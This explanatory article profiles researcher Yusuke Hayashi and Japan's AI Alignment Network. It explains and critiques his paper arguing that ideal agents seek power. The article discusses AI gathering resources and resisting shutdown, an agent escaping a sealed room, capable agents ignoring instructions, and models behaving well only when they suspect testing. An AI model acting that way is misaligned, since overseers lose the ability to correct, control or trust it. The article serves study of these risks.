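# Yusuke Hayashi and the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN) in Japan

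## Who Yusuke Hayashi is and what ALIGN does

Yusuke Hayashi (林祐輔) is a Japanese researcher who moved into artificial intelligence from physics and central banking. He is a director of the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), a Japanese non-profit that researches AI alignment, builds a community of people working on it, and explains it to the public. Several people in Japanese AI research share his name, but his slides list his ALIGN affiliation.

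AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what people intend and value. Suppose a company trains a customer-service system to close complaints quickly, and the system learns to close them without solving anything. The fault is in the system's target, which was only a stand-in for what the company wanted, and not in its abilities. Alignment researchers study small failures of this kind, but many worry much more about the same failure in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across most kinds of task. They worry more because people could no longer count on catching such a system's mistakes.

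Researchers disagree about whose intentions AI should be aligned with. Koichi Takahashi, ALIGN's chair, showed two definitions of alignment on one slide at a public forum in Yokohama (Takahashi, 2024, *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan*). Under the first, taken from an interim scientific report published by the British government, an aligned system has goals and behaviour in line with its developer's values and intentions. The second comes from Tan Zhi Xuan, a doctoral researcher at MIT, who wants systems that "robustly act in our collective interests". A system that perfectly obeyed a fraudulent developer would meet the first definition but not the second. Takahashi's map of the field includes both, ranging from fitting today's language models to their developers and users, which he calls alignment in the narrow sense, to a whole society in which people, AI and AGI live in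 harmony. Hayashi has worked at both ends of that range, studying the internal workings of individual models and whether a mixed population of humans and AI systems could be stable.

### From black holes to the Bank of Japan

According to *Hayashi Yusuke*, a biography that the arts and technology centre Civic Creative Base Tokyo (CCBT) last updated in August 2025, Hayashi's graduate research was on quantum entanglement in the early universe and around black holes. When parts of a quantum system are entangled, nobody can fully describe one part on its own. A black hole's horizon hides part of the system from anyone outside, so what observers can know depends on where they are. Yet the equations leave out the observer, and Hayashi came to think that many physical models have this gap.

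He then joined the Bank of Japan and ran into something similar. A central bank has to guess how households and firms will respond to its policy, so it needs some account of how they make decisions. In the same biography, Hayashi complains that no sound framework exists for rational decision-making by citizens and companies. Many economists would dispute that. Since the 1940s they have had expected utility theory, in which an agent gives every outcome a value, weighs it by its probability and picks the action with the highest total, though they disagree about how far real people behave that way. The complaint makes more sense coming from a physicist, because expected utility theory starts with an agent that already has beliefs and preferences, and it offers no test for which physical systems count as agents.

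The physics and the economics are linked by the question of what makes something an agent and how an agent decides. This matters in alignment because whether to treat an AI system as a tool or as a party to a decision depends in part on the answer. The biography was written after he moved to ALIGN and may make the link look neater than it was, since most people's careers look more orderly when they retell them. But the interest also appears in his research. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), which he wrote with Takahashi, is about what an ideally capable agent would seek.

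The biography gives no dates for any of this, but ALIGN's rosters show when he held two later jobs. In June 2024 Takahashi listed him as a senior researcher at Digital Design Inc. A year later, *AIアライメントの新たな地平* ("A new horizon for AI alignment") (Hayashi, 2025) listed him as chief research officer of another company, Humanity Brain, and gave the Bank of Japan as his background and physics and machine learning as his fields.

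Both rosters list Hayashi as a director (理事) of ALIGN, and neither lists him as a founder. Takahashi, who runs a laboratory at the national research institute RIKEN and holds a post at Keio University, is the chair. Ryota Kanai, a neuroscientist and the chief executive of the Tokyo company Araya, is the co-founder. Ippei Fujisawa, a physicist at Araya, and Hiroshi Yamakawa, who chairs the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, are also directors.

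### How ALIGN began

ALIGN was founded in 2023. Takahashi gives that year in the abstract for his talk of 30 June 2024, on the programme page for *WCCI 2024 AIガバナンス公開フォーラム* (2024), an AI governance forum that the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) helped to organise. One of his slides from the talk has "established Sep. 2024", a date that was still in the future. It probably should have read September 2023. Someone may have confused the founding date with that of a large public event the network was planning for September 2024.

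Japan had by then been discussing AI governance for most of a decade. Takahashi's abstract cites academic meetings on AI and society in 2014 and draft guidelines that the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications issued in 2017. Most of this discussion was about immediate risks, such as bias, privacy and copyright. Few people in Japan paid attention to what more capable systems might do later, and Takahashi considered Japan's presence in alignment research minor.

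In January 2023, a group of mostly English-speaking residents started AI Safety Tokyo, a seminar and reading group that now "works alongside" ALIGN, according to its *自己紹介* ("Self-introduction"). On 11 and 12 March, Conjecture, a London AI safety company, and Kanai's company Araya held the Japan AI Alignment Conference in Kudan, central Tokyo. According to Conjecture and Araya's *Event details* (2023), they wanted to bring together Western and Japanese researchers who had worked on AI safety mostly independently of one another. The hosts also wrote a memo in English and Japanese on how alignment differs from AI safety, for Japanese guests who wanted to learn the idea beforehand.

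The organisers meant the first day to give everyone common ground. The *JAC2023 Agenda* (2023) lists an opening talk by Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, and a conversation between Kanai and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who now funds work on catastrophic risk. These were to be followed by an introduction to alignment, presentations of Japanese research and discussion in groups of five. In the afternoon, Leahy and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, were to take questions before the participants split into groups by theme, such as interpretability and policy. On the second day, participants were to give talks of 15 to 30 minutes each, then try to turn the discussion into research proposals and career paths. Jan Kulveit offered a talk on active inference, a theory from neuroscience, as a general theory of agency, which is very close to Hayashi's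 question. But Hayashi is not listed as a speaker on the conference website or in the agenda, and there is no record that he attended.

The hosts had planned for 30 to 40 people, but 65 took part: 27 from Japan, 21 from the West and 17 online. In a survey afterwards, 91% of respondents said they would recommend the conference to a friend. Nearly all the respondents from Japan said they knew more about alignment than before. Westerners tended to get less out of it, and one found it no help at all. The organisers judged the event a success by its own aims but openly acknowledged problems. It fell on the same weekend as a RIKEN event, which reduced Japanese attendance. They had also struggled to explain alignment ideas to people who spoke another language and started from different basic concepts, and they resolved to be less technical next time.

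A satisfaction survey cannot show whether anybody changed what they work on. The organisers knew this and left open whether they had started a lasting conversation in Japan, but there were some early signs that they had. Participants opened a Slack channel on alignment in Japan, which soon had nearly 150 members, and a few of them began translating alignment texts into Japanese. Araya hired at least one researcher to work on alignment full time. Wired Japan covered the conference and interviewed Kanai.

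The best evidence that ALIGN grew out of the conference is the overlap in people and institutions. Kanai, who was scheduled to close the second day, went on to co-found the network. Yamakawa, whose proposed talk was on "digital sapience", became one of its directors. Takahashi is affiliated with the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, RIKEN and Keio University, which were all on the hosts' list of expected institutions. This overlap doesn't prove that ALIGN depended on the conference. Takahashi had been writing about scenarios for future machine intelligence since 2018 and might well have started something anyway.

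### What the network does

In June 2024 Takahashi set ALIGN the goal of making alignment "a normal part of public discussion, research, and policy consideration in Japan" within eighteen months. This was ambitious for a network that relied largely on volunteers and graduate students. Ryuichi Maruyama held the title of chief operating officer tentatively in both 2024 and 2025. The 2024 roster listed one outside adviser, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety in the United States. The 2025 roster also lists David Dalrymple of the British research agency ARIA.

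Takahashi gave that talk at a forum in Yokohama that was one of ALIGN's larger public efforts. The flyer, OIST's *AIガバナンス公開フォーラム* (2024), lists the network as one of nine organisers. The forum ran from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. and was free to anyone who registered. Takahashi spoke between Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known computer scientists to have warned about advanced AI. Akiko Murakami, who heads the government-backed Japan AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI), spoke in the afternoon.

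Takahashi also announced there that ALIGN would hold its flagship event on 9 September 2024, with guests from universities, industry and government. This appears to be the symposium that Shoka Kadoi, who attended, described in an online comment the next day. The symposium celebrated ALIGN's establishment. Representatives of Japan AISI and of an industry body, the AI Governance Association, told the audience that they wanted to work with ALIGN and with each other. Kadoi noted that none of these organisations had existed a year and a half earlier.

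Online talks are the most regular part of ALIGN's programme. The network had held its second webinar by mid-2024 and held its thirteenth on 25 January 2025. For the second, AI Alignment Network's *#2 Tan Zhi Xuan on the pluralism in AI Alignment*, ALIGN and co-host Mari Izumikawa invited the MIT researcher whose definition Takahashi quotes. Tan spoke about how to align AI with a public whose members hold different values, and 22 people attended. At the thirteenth, AI Alignment Network's *ALIGN Webinar #13 with Allison Duettmann* (2025), 35 people heard the head of the Foresight Institute argue for differential technology development, the idea that society should speed up technologies that make it safer so that they arrive before the dangerous ones, instead of trying to slow everything down.

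*ALIGN Webinar #14 with Vanessa Kosoy*, on infra-Bayesian physicalism, was the most difficult of the three and the best attended, with 61 people. In most mathematical models of an intelligent agent, the agent forms hypotheses about its own stream of observations, as if the world were arranged around it. Kosoy's hypotheses instead describe a world of computations in which the agent has no privileged place. She hopes this will help with learning human values from behaviour, among other problems. The missing observer is a theme here too, in a different branch of mathematics, so it is easy to see why a network with Hayashi on its board would be interested.

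These later webinars lasted an hour, with 45 minutes for the talk and ten for discussion. The speakers used English, and the audience could ask questions in Japanese. ALIGN's study groups are held in Japanese. In *勉強会しませんか* ("Shall we hold a study group?"), AI Safety Tokyo says that its own meetings are in English and points Japanese speakers to ALIGN's. By June 2024 ALIGN had groups on AI governance, mechanistic interpretability (trying to work out what happens inside a trained model) and "guaranteed safe AI" (which aims to prove mathematically that a system will stay within limits). The two organisations also exchange speakers, and Hayashi presented his 2025 paper at AI Safety Tokyo.

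ALIGN planned to launch an introductory course on alignment on 10 July 2024, which Takahashi called the first in Japanese. The network also ran a "Superintelligence Future Scenario Contest" with the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, the country's main academic society for AI. Ties to academic AI matter for a group like ALIGN because it could otherwise end up talking mostly to people who already agree with it. At the society's annual conference in May 2025, Ryota Takatsuki, a researcher at ALIGN and the University of Tokyo, helped organise a session of five papers, two of which had authors from ALIGN.

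Takahashi counted about 100 active members in ALIGN's Slack workspace in June 2024, and Hayashi gave a figure of more than 290 community members in June 2025. It is hard to tell from these figures how much the community grew, because the first covers only active members and many people in large Slack workspaces never post. The 61 people who attended Kosoy's webinar would make up about a fifth of the 2025 membership, even if all of them were members. ALIGN is a small organisation, but Kadoi found that it offered a place, rare in Japan, where researchers from several fields discussed existential risk mainly in Japanese.

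On 1 January 2026 a second centre of activity, the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, began work within ALIGN to pursue the coexistence of humans and AI. It collects money through ALIGN's donation page, where donors have to enter the chapter's name (Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, *Donation*). Hayashi had already spoken at one of the dialogues that led to the chapter. Since late 2024 his talks have mostly been on a related theme, collective predictive coding, Tadahiro Taniguchi's theory that a group forms shared symbols by jointly inferring a model of the world. Hayashi (2024) presented *On the Collective Predictive Coding Hypothesis and the Phase Transition Phenomena* at a workshop of Japanese philosophers of science.

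### Singular learning theory

Hayashi's other line of research at ALIGN concerns how language models change as they train, and it uses singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe. If a model's parameters are pictured as a landscape in which height is error, training moves downhill to a low point, and the theory measures how much of the surrounding ground lies less than a small height $\epsilon$ above it. That volume shrinks roughly as $\epsilon^{\lambda}$, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats the exponent $\lambda$, the local learning coefficient, as a measure of the model's effective complexity at that point. For example, if a model has two parameters and its error is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the low ground is a disc with an area proportional to $\epsilon$, so $\lambda$ is 1. If the error is $w_1^2$ alone, the low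 ground is a long strip with an area proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, and $\lambda$ drops to ½ because the model uses only one of its two parameters. A rise in $\lambda$ during training may therefore mark the moment when a model picks up some new structure in its data. Hayashi's project was to find those moments in transformers, the networks behind current language models, by tracking the coefficient at each training step, and Takahashi listed the resulting paper as under review in June 2024. (His slide has "global" coefficients, which is odd, since the model and the data normally fix the global coefficient, while the local one changes during training.) Such a measure is useful because, as *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024) explains, no parameter in such a model has a unique role, so nobody can tell from the parameters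 alone whether the model has learned what its designer intended. But $\lambda$ is a single number, so if it shows that something changed at step 10,000, researchers need other methods to find out what. Hayashi acknowledged in 2025 that calculating the error exactly is hard even for toy models, and he illustrated the approach with other people's results on attention heads, the components of a transformer that relate one word to another. Researchers have since applied the theory to much larger models, as in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026).

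## Hayashi's argument that the most capable AI would seek power

Many alignment researchers worry that a very capable AI would seek power, meaning that it would gather resources and resist being switched off, whatever its builders wanted from it. The usual explanation is that power is useful for reaching other goals. An agent that wants to cure a disease can do more with money and computers than without them, and it can do nothing once it is switched off. In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, posted on 20 February 2025 and revised on 3 March, Hayashi and Takahashi argue that an ideal agent would also seek power out of curiosity, even where power brought no immediate reward. The paper later appeared in the proceedings of the AGI 2025 conference.

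If they are right, choosing an AI's goals carefully would not be enough to make it safe. Even an AI scientist whose only goal was to find the truth might try to control more and more instruments and computers. Their argument uses two idealised agents, AIXI and Self-AIXI, and a measure of control called empowerment.

### AIXI and Self-AIXI

AIXI is Marcus Hutter's uncomputable mathematical model of an agent that earns the most reward across all computable environments. It begins with every computable hypothesis about how its surroundings respond to its actions, and it gives simpler hypotheses more weight. One that takes 10 bits to write down starts with about a thousand times the weight of one that takes 20. After each observation, AIXI shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted it well. It then takes the action

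$$a_t = \arg\max_a Q^*_\xi(h_{<t}, a)$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is everything the agent has done and seen so far, $\xi$ is the weighted mixture of hypotheses, and $Q^*_\xi$ is the reward AIXI can expect if it takes action $a$ now and acts optimally from then on. Calculating $Q^*_\xi$ requires a search through all future plans, which no real computer could do. AIXI gets the highest possible score for Legg-Hutter intelligence, which is an agent's average reward over all computable environments, with simpler ones given more weight.

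Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, proposed an agent that replaces most of this search with learning. Self-AIXI keeps a second mixture, $\zeta$, made up of policies (rules for what to do in each situation), and uses it to predict its own actions. It is somewhat like a chess player who judges each move by how well they would do if they played it and then carried on as usual, instead of calculating every line to the end. The player picks the best move, and over time this changes how they usually play. Self-AIXI maximises $Q^\zeta_\xi$, the reward it expects if it takes an action and then behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that people plan in much the same way, since we make plans without knowing for sure which strategy we will end up following.

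Catt and colleagues also tested computable approximations of both agents. The Self-AIXI version did better than the AIXI version in three environments and equally well in the other two.

### Empowerment and the central identity

Empowerment is how much an agent's choice of actions can affect what happens next, measured in bits. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv define it in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* as the greatest possible mutual information between the agent's actions and what it later senses. Mutual information is how much you learn about one thing by observing another. If an agent picks at random among four actions and you can tell from the outcome exactly which one it took, the outcome carries 2 bits of information about the action. If all four actions lead to the same outcome, that outcome carries none.

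Their first experiment put an agent on an endless grid, where it could stand still or step to any of the four neighbouring squares. Over five steps it could reach 61 squares, which gave it $\log_2 61$, or about 5.9 bits, of empowerment. Its empowerment rose to as much as 7.8 bits near a box it could push, because it could also decide where the box ended up, and fell slightly near a box it could not move. Klyubin and colleagues compared empowerment to money and status, and summed up their advice as "everything else being equal, keep your options open".

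Empowerment is usually too hard to calculate exactly, so researchers often use an estimate called variational empowerment. They train a model to guess which actions led to a given outcome. Bad guesses make the estimate too low. The shortfall is a KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical.

In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi apply this to Self-AIXI. In place of the true distribution over actions they put the optimal policy, $\pi^*$, and in place of the guess they put the agent's learned policy, $\zeta$. Leaving out the sum over time steps, their central identity is

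$$\mathcal{E}_\phi = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \zeta) + \mathcal{I}$$

Variational empowerment equals empowerment minus the divergence between the optimal policy and the learned one. For example, if the best policy is always to turn left and Self-AIXI's model of itself assigns turning left a probability of one half, the divergence is 1 bit. The divergence falls to zero when that probability reaches one.

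As Self-AIXI learns, its policy approaches AIXI's and the KL term falls to zero. Variational empowerment rises as the KL term falls, so an agent that has finished learning has maximised it. Empowerment is high in states with many options, and Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that the ideal agent will seek out such states and try to stay in them. They describe this drive as curiosity because they also derive the KL term from free energy, which is low when an agent predicts its observations well without straying far from its prior beliefs.

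Hayashi and Takahashi contrast their account with two earlier ones. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), Michael Cohen and colleagues designed an agent whose reward depends only on what happens inside a sealed room, so it has nothing to gain from power outside. Both papers treat reward as the reason for seeking power. If Hayashi and Takahashi are right, Cohen's agent might still try to get out of the room.

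### Does learning make an agent seek options?

The objections in this part come from working through the equations, not from a published critique. The main one is that a KL term of zero makes the estimate of empowerment exact but gives the agent no reason to move to a state where empowerment is higher.

An agent might be in a room, where its four actions lead to four different states, or in a corridor, where all four lead to the same state. Its empowerment is therefore 2 bits in the room and 0 bits in the corridor. If the agent's model of itself is at first off by 1 bit in each place, its variational empowerment is 1 bit in the room and −1 bit in the corridor. Once it has learned its best policy perfectly, the KL term is zero in both places, and variational empowerment reaches its maximum in each, 2 bits in the room and 0 in the corridor. But nothing the agent has learned gives it a reason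 to leave the corridor if it is there.

The argument uses "maximised" in two senses. In the identity, the maximum is over guesses, with the state held fixed. To conclude that the agent seeks power, Hayashi and Takahashi need a maximum over states, which would require the agent to value empowerment when it decides where to go. AIXI values reward, so it will walk down the corridor if the reward is at the end.

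The substitution of policies into the identity is also doubtful. Both of the original distributions give the probability that the agent took each action, given the outcome, whereas a policy gives the probability that it will take each action, given the situation. If the agent in the room has a policy of picking each action with probability ¼, anybody who sees which state it ended up in still knows for certain which action it took. So the two kinds of distribution differ even in this simple case, and Hayashi and Takahashi give no argument for treating them as the same.

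Empowerment also measures what an agent could do rather than what it does. It is calculated for whichever mix of actions would carry the most information. A reward maximiser in the room might take the third action every time because that action leads to the reward. An observer would then learn nothing new about its actions from the outcomes, so the actual mutual information is zero, although its empowerment is still 2 bits.

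The KL term itself is a new addition to Self-AIXI. The paper's abstract calls it one of the framework's "established terms", but Catt and colleagues have no such term in their definition, and Hayashi and Takahashi acknowledge in the body of the paper that the original agent is the case where the term's weight, $\lambda$, is zero. Their version picks the action that maximises the quantity below, in which every term also depends on the agent's history:

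$$Q^\zeta_\xi(a) - \lambda \, [\ln \pi^*(a) - \ln \zeta(a)]$$

To follow this rule, the agent would already have to know $\pi^*$, which is what it is trying to learn. With a positive $\lambda$, as in the main text, the rule also seems to push the agent away from the optimal policy. If the optimal policy takes action A 80% of the time and the agent's current policy takes it 40% of the time, the bracket is positive, so the rule penalises A even though the agent should take it more often. At one point the appendix makes $\lambda$ negative, which would make the rule favour A instead.

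The wrong sign is easy to fix, but the conclusion still would not follow. The corrected term would pull the agent towards the optimal policy wherever that policy led, including down the corridor. Hayashi and Takahashi also say in the same appendix that the term stops affecting the agent's choices when the optimal policy always picks a single action. AIXI's policy normally does this, because it takes the action with the highest expected reward.

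### Value and policy

The argument also depends on the KL term reaching zero. For this, Hayashi and Takahashi rely on the result that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI. But Catt and colleagues proved that the two agents' expected *rewards* converge, which does not mean that the agents end up taking the same actions.

If two doors hide the same prize, AIXI might break the tie by always going left, while Self-AIXI gets into the habit of going right. Both earn the same reward. But as Self-AIXI grows more certain that it will go right, the KL term, which measures the divergence between AIXI's policy and its own, grows without limit. The term reaches 10 bits when Self-AIXI's model of itself gives the left door a probability of 1 in 1,024.

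Even the result about rewards depends on Catt and colleagues' assumption that Self-AIXI is "sensible off-policy", which means roughly that it would not fall much further short of the best possible reward after some other action than after the one it actually takes. They conjectured that this holds outside some exotic cases but did not prove it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) has since given a proof that Self-AIXI does not always converge to AIXI. This might happen when a large reward lies several steps down a path that the agent has never followed. AIXI would plan all the steps to the reward, but Self-AIXI would predict that it would turn back as usual after the first step, and so would have no reason to take it.

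Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, avoided the condition by proving that Self-AIXI comes as close as you like to optimal reward if it sometimes acts at random. This supports Self-AIXI as a theory of intelligence, but the result is again about reward, and it doesn't change the example of the two doors.

### The reply from exploration

Hayashi and Takahashi's reply is the most plausible part of their paper. An agent can learn the best policy only if it sees enough of the world. AIXI can consider every possible future, but an agent that learns from experience may get stuck with a mediocre policy and never discover a better one. It learns very little in the corridor, where nothing it does makes any difference, but in the room it can try things and see what happens. So an agent that has to learn needs some drive towards places where it has control, and empowerment would provide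 one.

They illustrate this with a choice between two regions that offer the same short-term reward. The agent has many possible actions and partial knowledge in the first region, and fewer actions and less information in the second. They say an agent that cared only about reward might be indifferent, whereas an empowerment-seeking agent would pick the first region because it offers more chances to discover valuable strategies.

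This seems right but incomplete. Strategies are valuable because they bring reward later, so a far-sighted reward maximiser would also pick the first region, and AIXI is as far-sighted as an agent can be. The example is very close to Turner's account, in which agents keep their options open because options help them get reward. It would separate the two accounts only if both regions offered the same reward over the agent's whole future, and then it is unclear why AIXI would prefer either one.

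Curiosity and control also don't always go together. An astronomer can learn an enormous amount about a distant star without affecting it, while someone in a familiar kitchen has a great deal of control and almost nothing left to learn. Sometimes the two conflict. Catt and colleagues cite a result that agents meeting certain stricter standards of optimality, which require them to keep exploring, eventually die. Klyubin and colleagues suggest treating a dead agent as one whose actions all have the same effect, so its empowerment is zero. An agent that cared about its empowerment would therefore sometimes have to be less curious.

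An agent also doesn't need empowerment to explore. Kim and Lee's own agent, AIQI, predicts the total reward from each action and takes the action with the highest prediction, but occasionally takes a random one instead. They proved that it gets arbitrarily close to optimal reward if its hypotheses include the true one. Random exploration may be very slow, so an empowerment bonus might well make a practical agent more efficient, but Hayashi and Takahashi's conclusion was about what ideal agents must do.

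Even AIXI does not explore thoroughly. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) reports that it learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't take, and that it fails to become optimal in some computable environments. If AIXI starts out convinced that leaving the corridor is disastrous, it may never leave, and so never learn that it was wrong. An agent with a strong drive to explore would behave differently from AIXI, so being ideal in AIXI's sense does not imply having that drive.

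Parts of the paper fit a much weaker claim than the one in its title. On this reading, an agent designed to value empowerment will seek states with many options, at least while the reward for empowerment lasts. Hayashi and Takahashi write that they "adopt" variational empowerment as an intrinsic reward, so the designer chooses to include it. They also say the designer can tune or gradually reduce its weight so that ordinary reward eventually dominates. The weaker claim is true and worth worrying about, since AI developers might add such a reward to make their systems learn faster.

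### The autonomy dilemma

In his talk of 7 June 2025, Hayashi drew a practical dilemma from the paper. An agent cannot become AIXI without maximising empowerment, so developers will have to make their agents more autonomous to reach AGI. But more autonomous agents tend not to follow their users' instructions. Hayashi (2025) had presented the same dilemma nine days earlier in *20250529_AGI開発のジレンマ* ("The dilemma of AGI development"), at the conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence.

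The first step depends on the argument above and shares its problems. It also assumes that a requirement for becoming AIXI is a requirement for AGI, which need not be true. A system could match humans at nearly every kind of task and, like humans, be nowhere near AIXI.

The second step treats empowerment as if it were autonomy, which in ordinary speech is about who decides. A surgical robot that does exactly what the surgeon tells it may have very high empowerment, because the movements it can make have large and distinct effects. Empowerment counts those movements whether or not the robot is free to choose among them.

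*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel et al., 2025) offers the closest thing to formal support for the dilemma. It uses the same measure for an agent's empowerment, which is its influence on what it observes, and its plasticity, which is the influence of what it observes on the agent. It proves that the two are in tension. An instruction is something an agent observes, so an agent with no plasticity could not follow instructions. This gives Hayashi's worry a firmer basis than the KL term does. But plasticity is not the same as obedience, because an agent that any stranger can talk into anything is also highly plastic. A developer also can't infer from the tension alone how much obedience an AI would lose for a given gain in capability.

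### What evidence would count

Hayashi and Takahashi report no experiments, and real AI systems are so far from AIXI that it is hard to say what the theory predicts about them. The simplest reading of the dilemma is that more capable agents will be harder to keep within bounds. Even that would be difficult to test. If researchers gave a series of models the same chance to break the rules, the newer, more capable ones might break them less often but also say more often that they were being tested. It would then be unclear whether they would follow the rules outside a test.

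Whether such a result would count against the dilemma depends on why the newer models had a lower rate. If they held back because they thought somebody was watching, we would learn little about what they would do unobserved. If their developer had simply trained them better, the result would suggest that developers can make agents more capable without making them less obedient. In either case we would learn little about curiosity, because an agent that breaks the rules to complete its task is behaving as the older, reward-based accounts would predict.

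An experiment could separate the two accounts more clearly. Researchers could train an agent in a small world with two routes that give exactly the same total reward over its lifetime, one through places with many options and one through places with few. They would let it explore until it had nothing left to learn about either route, and then watch which one it took. If it favoured the route with more options only while it was still learning, exploration would explain its behaviour. If it kept favouring that route afterwards, without a bonus for doing so, Hayashi and Takahashi would have evidence for the kind of power-seeking that their equations do not establish.

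## Hayashi's proposal to align humans and AI through shared language

Hayashi argued that more capable AI agents would tend to stop following instructions. If he is right, people will need another way to get along with them, and he proposes shared language. Humans and AI systems that keep communicating might come to share concepts and norms, which could guide what an AI does even when people can't command it.

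### Planning for a loss of control

Hiroshi Yamakawa, Hayashi's fellow director at ALIGN, had already been asking what to do if control fails. In *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches* (2024), Yamakawa called for a new field, Post-Singularity Symbiosis. Its premise is that humans will not be able to control superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) as they wish. Researchers would study what such an AI might want, look for ways to influence it, and help people adapt to living alongside it. Yamakawa concedes that superintelligence may be more than a century away, that humanity may decide not to build it, or that a way to control it may be found, so the field is preparation for a situation that may never arise. Hayashi commented on the article and is the only person Yamakawa thanks in it.

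A year later, in *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* (2025), Yamakawa condensed the idea into a single sentence for people to sign, which declares that humanity's most promising route is for humans, AIs and other intelligences to live together and protect each other's well-being. Tadahiro Taniguchi, the Kyoto University professor behind collective predictive coding, was one of nine early signatories. Hayashi was not among them, but he spoke at a public dialogue about the manifesto in July 2025. Nearly 200 people had signed by then, according to the Intelligence Symbiosis Initiative's *The 2nd Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue* (2025).

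One reader of the announcement objected that people would have to solve alignment before they could coexist as equals with a superintelligence, because otherwise it would eventually do something catastrophic. Another replied that coexistence need not be equal, and that the manifesto makes most sense if AI turns out to be partly aligned. That position is reasonable, though the announcement does call for "equal coexistence with AI". The reply also doesn't explain why a partly aligned AI would keep cooperating with people once they could no longer force it to.

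ALIGN's Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, which Yamakawa chairs, has organised this work since January 2026. Its council includes Taniguchi and an ALIGN director, apparently Hayashi, who is chief research officer of Humanity Brain and studies how shared beliefs emerge among many agents (Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, 2026).

### Free energy and collective predictive coding

Hayashi's theory of how humans and AI might come to share beliefs starts with free energy, which he and Takahashi also used in their paper on power-seeking. For a single agent it is

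$$F = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z) \,\|\, p(z)) - \mathbb{E}_q[\ln p(o \mid z)]$$

Here $p(z)$ is what the agent believed beforehand about the hidden state of the world, $q(z)$ is what it believes now, and $o$ is what it observes. The first term grows as the agent's beliefs move further from what it believed beforehand, and the second grows as its predictions get worse.

In his talks, Hayashi explains this with the example of a dog trying to work out what its owner is going to do. Using invented numbers, suppose the dog thinks there is a 20% chance of a walk. Its owner then picks up the lead, which he does 90% of the time before a walk and 10% of the time otherwise. If the dog keeps its belief at 20%, its free energy is 1.86, because that belief predicts the lead badly. If it becomes certain of a walk, its free energy is 1.71, because it has changed its belief too much. Free energy is lowest, at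 1.35, when the dog's belief is 69%, which is also the result given by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence. The dog can also lower its free energy by acting, such as fetching the lead itself, or by learning its owner's habits over time.

Taniguchi extended this from one agent to a group in his theory of collective predictive coding (CPC). *Atom as an Agent* (2026) gives the example of people looking at an apple from different angles. They see different things but come to share the word "apple", which the paper treats as something the group has jointly inferred.

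The inference can happen through a naming game. A speaker proposes a name for an object, and the listener compares how well the new name and the old one fit its own idea of the object. The listener accepts the new name if it fits at least as well, and accepts it half the time if it fits half as well. This is the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which statisticians use to sample from distributions they cannot calculate directly. After enough rounds, the names reflect what both players have observed, although neither has seen the other's observations.

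Taniguchi, Takagi and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Predictive Coding as Model of Science*, wrote down the free energy of a whole group. Hayashi was one of the five authors. Leaving out the agents' actions, it is

$$F = \mathbb{E}[\ln q(w \mid \{z^k\})] - \sum_k \mathbb{E}[\ln p(o^k \mid z^k, C^k)] - \sum_k \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{p(z^k \mid w)}{q(z^k \mid w, o^k)}\right]$$

where $w$ is the shared symbol and $z^k$, $o^k$ and $C^k$ are the private beliefs, observations and rewards of agent $k$. The second term measures how badly each agent predicts its own observations, and the third how far its beliefs stray from what the shared symbol would suggest. The first is the new, collective term. It cannot be split into one contribution per agent, and Hayashi describes it as a bond that unites the group.

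Taniguchi and colleagues say the collective term makes agents use the symbol consistently, but the algebra doesn't quite support this. On its own, that term is lowest when the group considers every symbol equally likely. So the influence on each agent's beliefs must come from the third term, which compares every agent with the same $w$.

They apply the theory to science. For example, several teams may test the same drug, each seeing only its own patients. When a team submits a paper, reviewers accept or reject it based on what they know, so the literature comes to reflect more evidence than any single team has. The scientists don't have to agree for this to work. But the process breaks down if there is a theory that nobody would propose, and it slows down if one group becomes so influential that the others stop following their own interests. Both problems could be serious in a society of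 AI agents, because thousands of agents might run on copies of the same model and so have the same blind spots.

### The control force

In *A New Mathematical Theory of Communication*, a talk at a CPC spring camp on 15 March, Hayashi (2025) contrasts this theory with the one Claude Shannon published in 1948. Shannon asked how to send a message accurately from a sender to a receiver. The two share a codebook from the start, as telegraph operators share Morse code, so Shannon didn't need to explain where the code came from or what the messages meant. Hayashi thinks humans and AI don't start with a shared codebook. People can interpret only part of a neural network's internal code, and he compares the rest to Wittgenstein's idea of a private language. CPC would explain how the two sides could build a codebook together.

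Hayashi says that CPC goes beyond Shannon's theory, which is a little unfair to Shannon, who deliberately left meaning out. The contrast also fits some AI systems better than others. A robot that forms its own categories from its sensors starts without a codebook, but a language model has learned an enormous number of human words before its first conversation.

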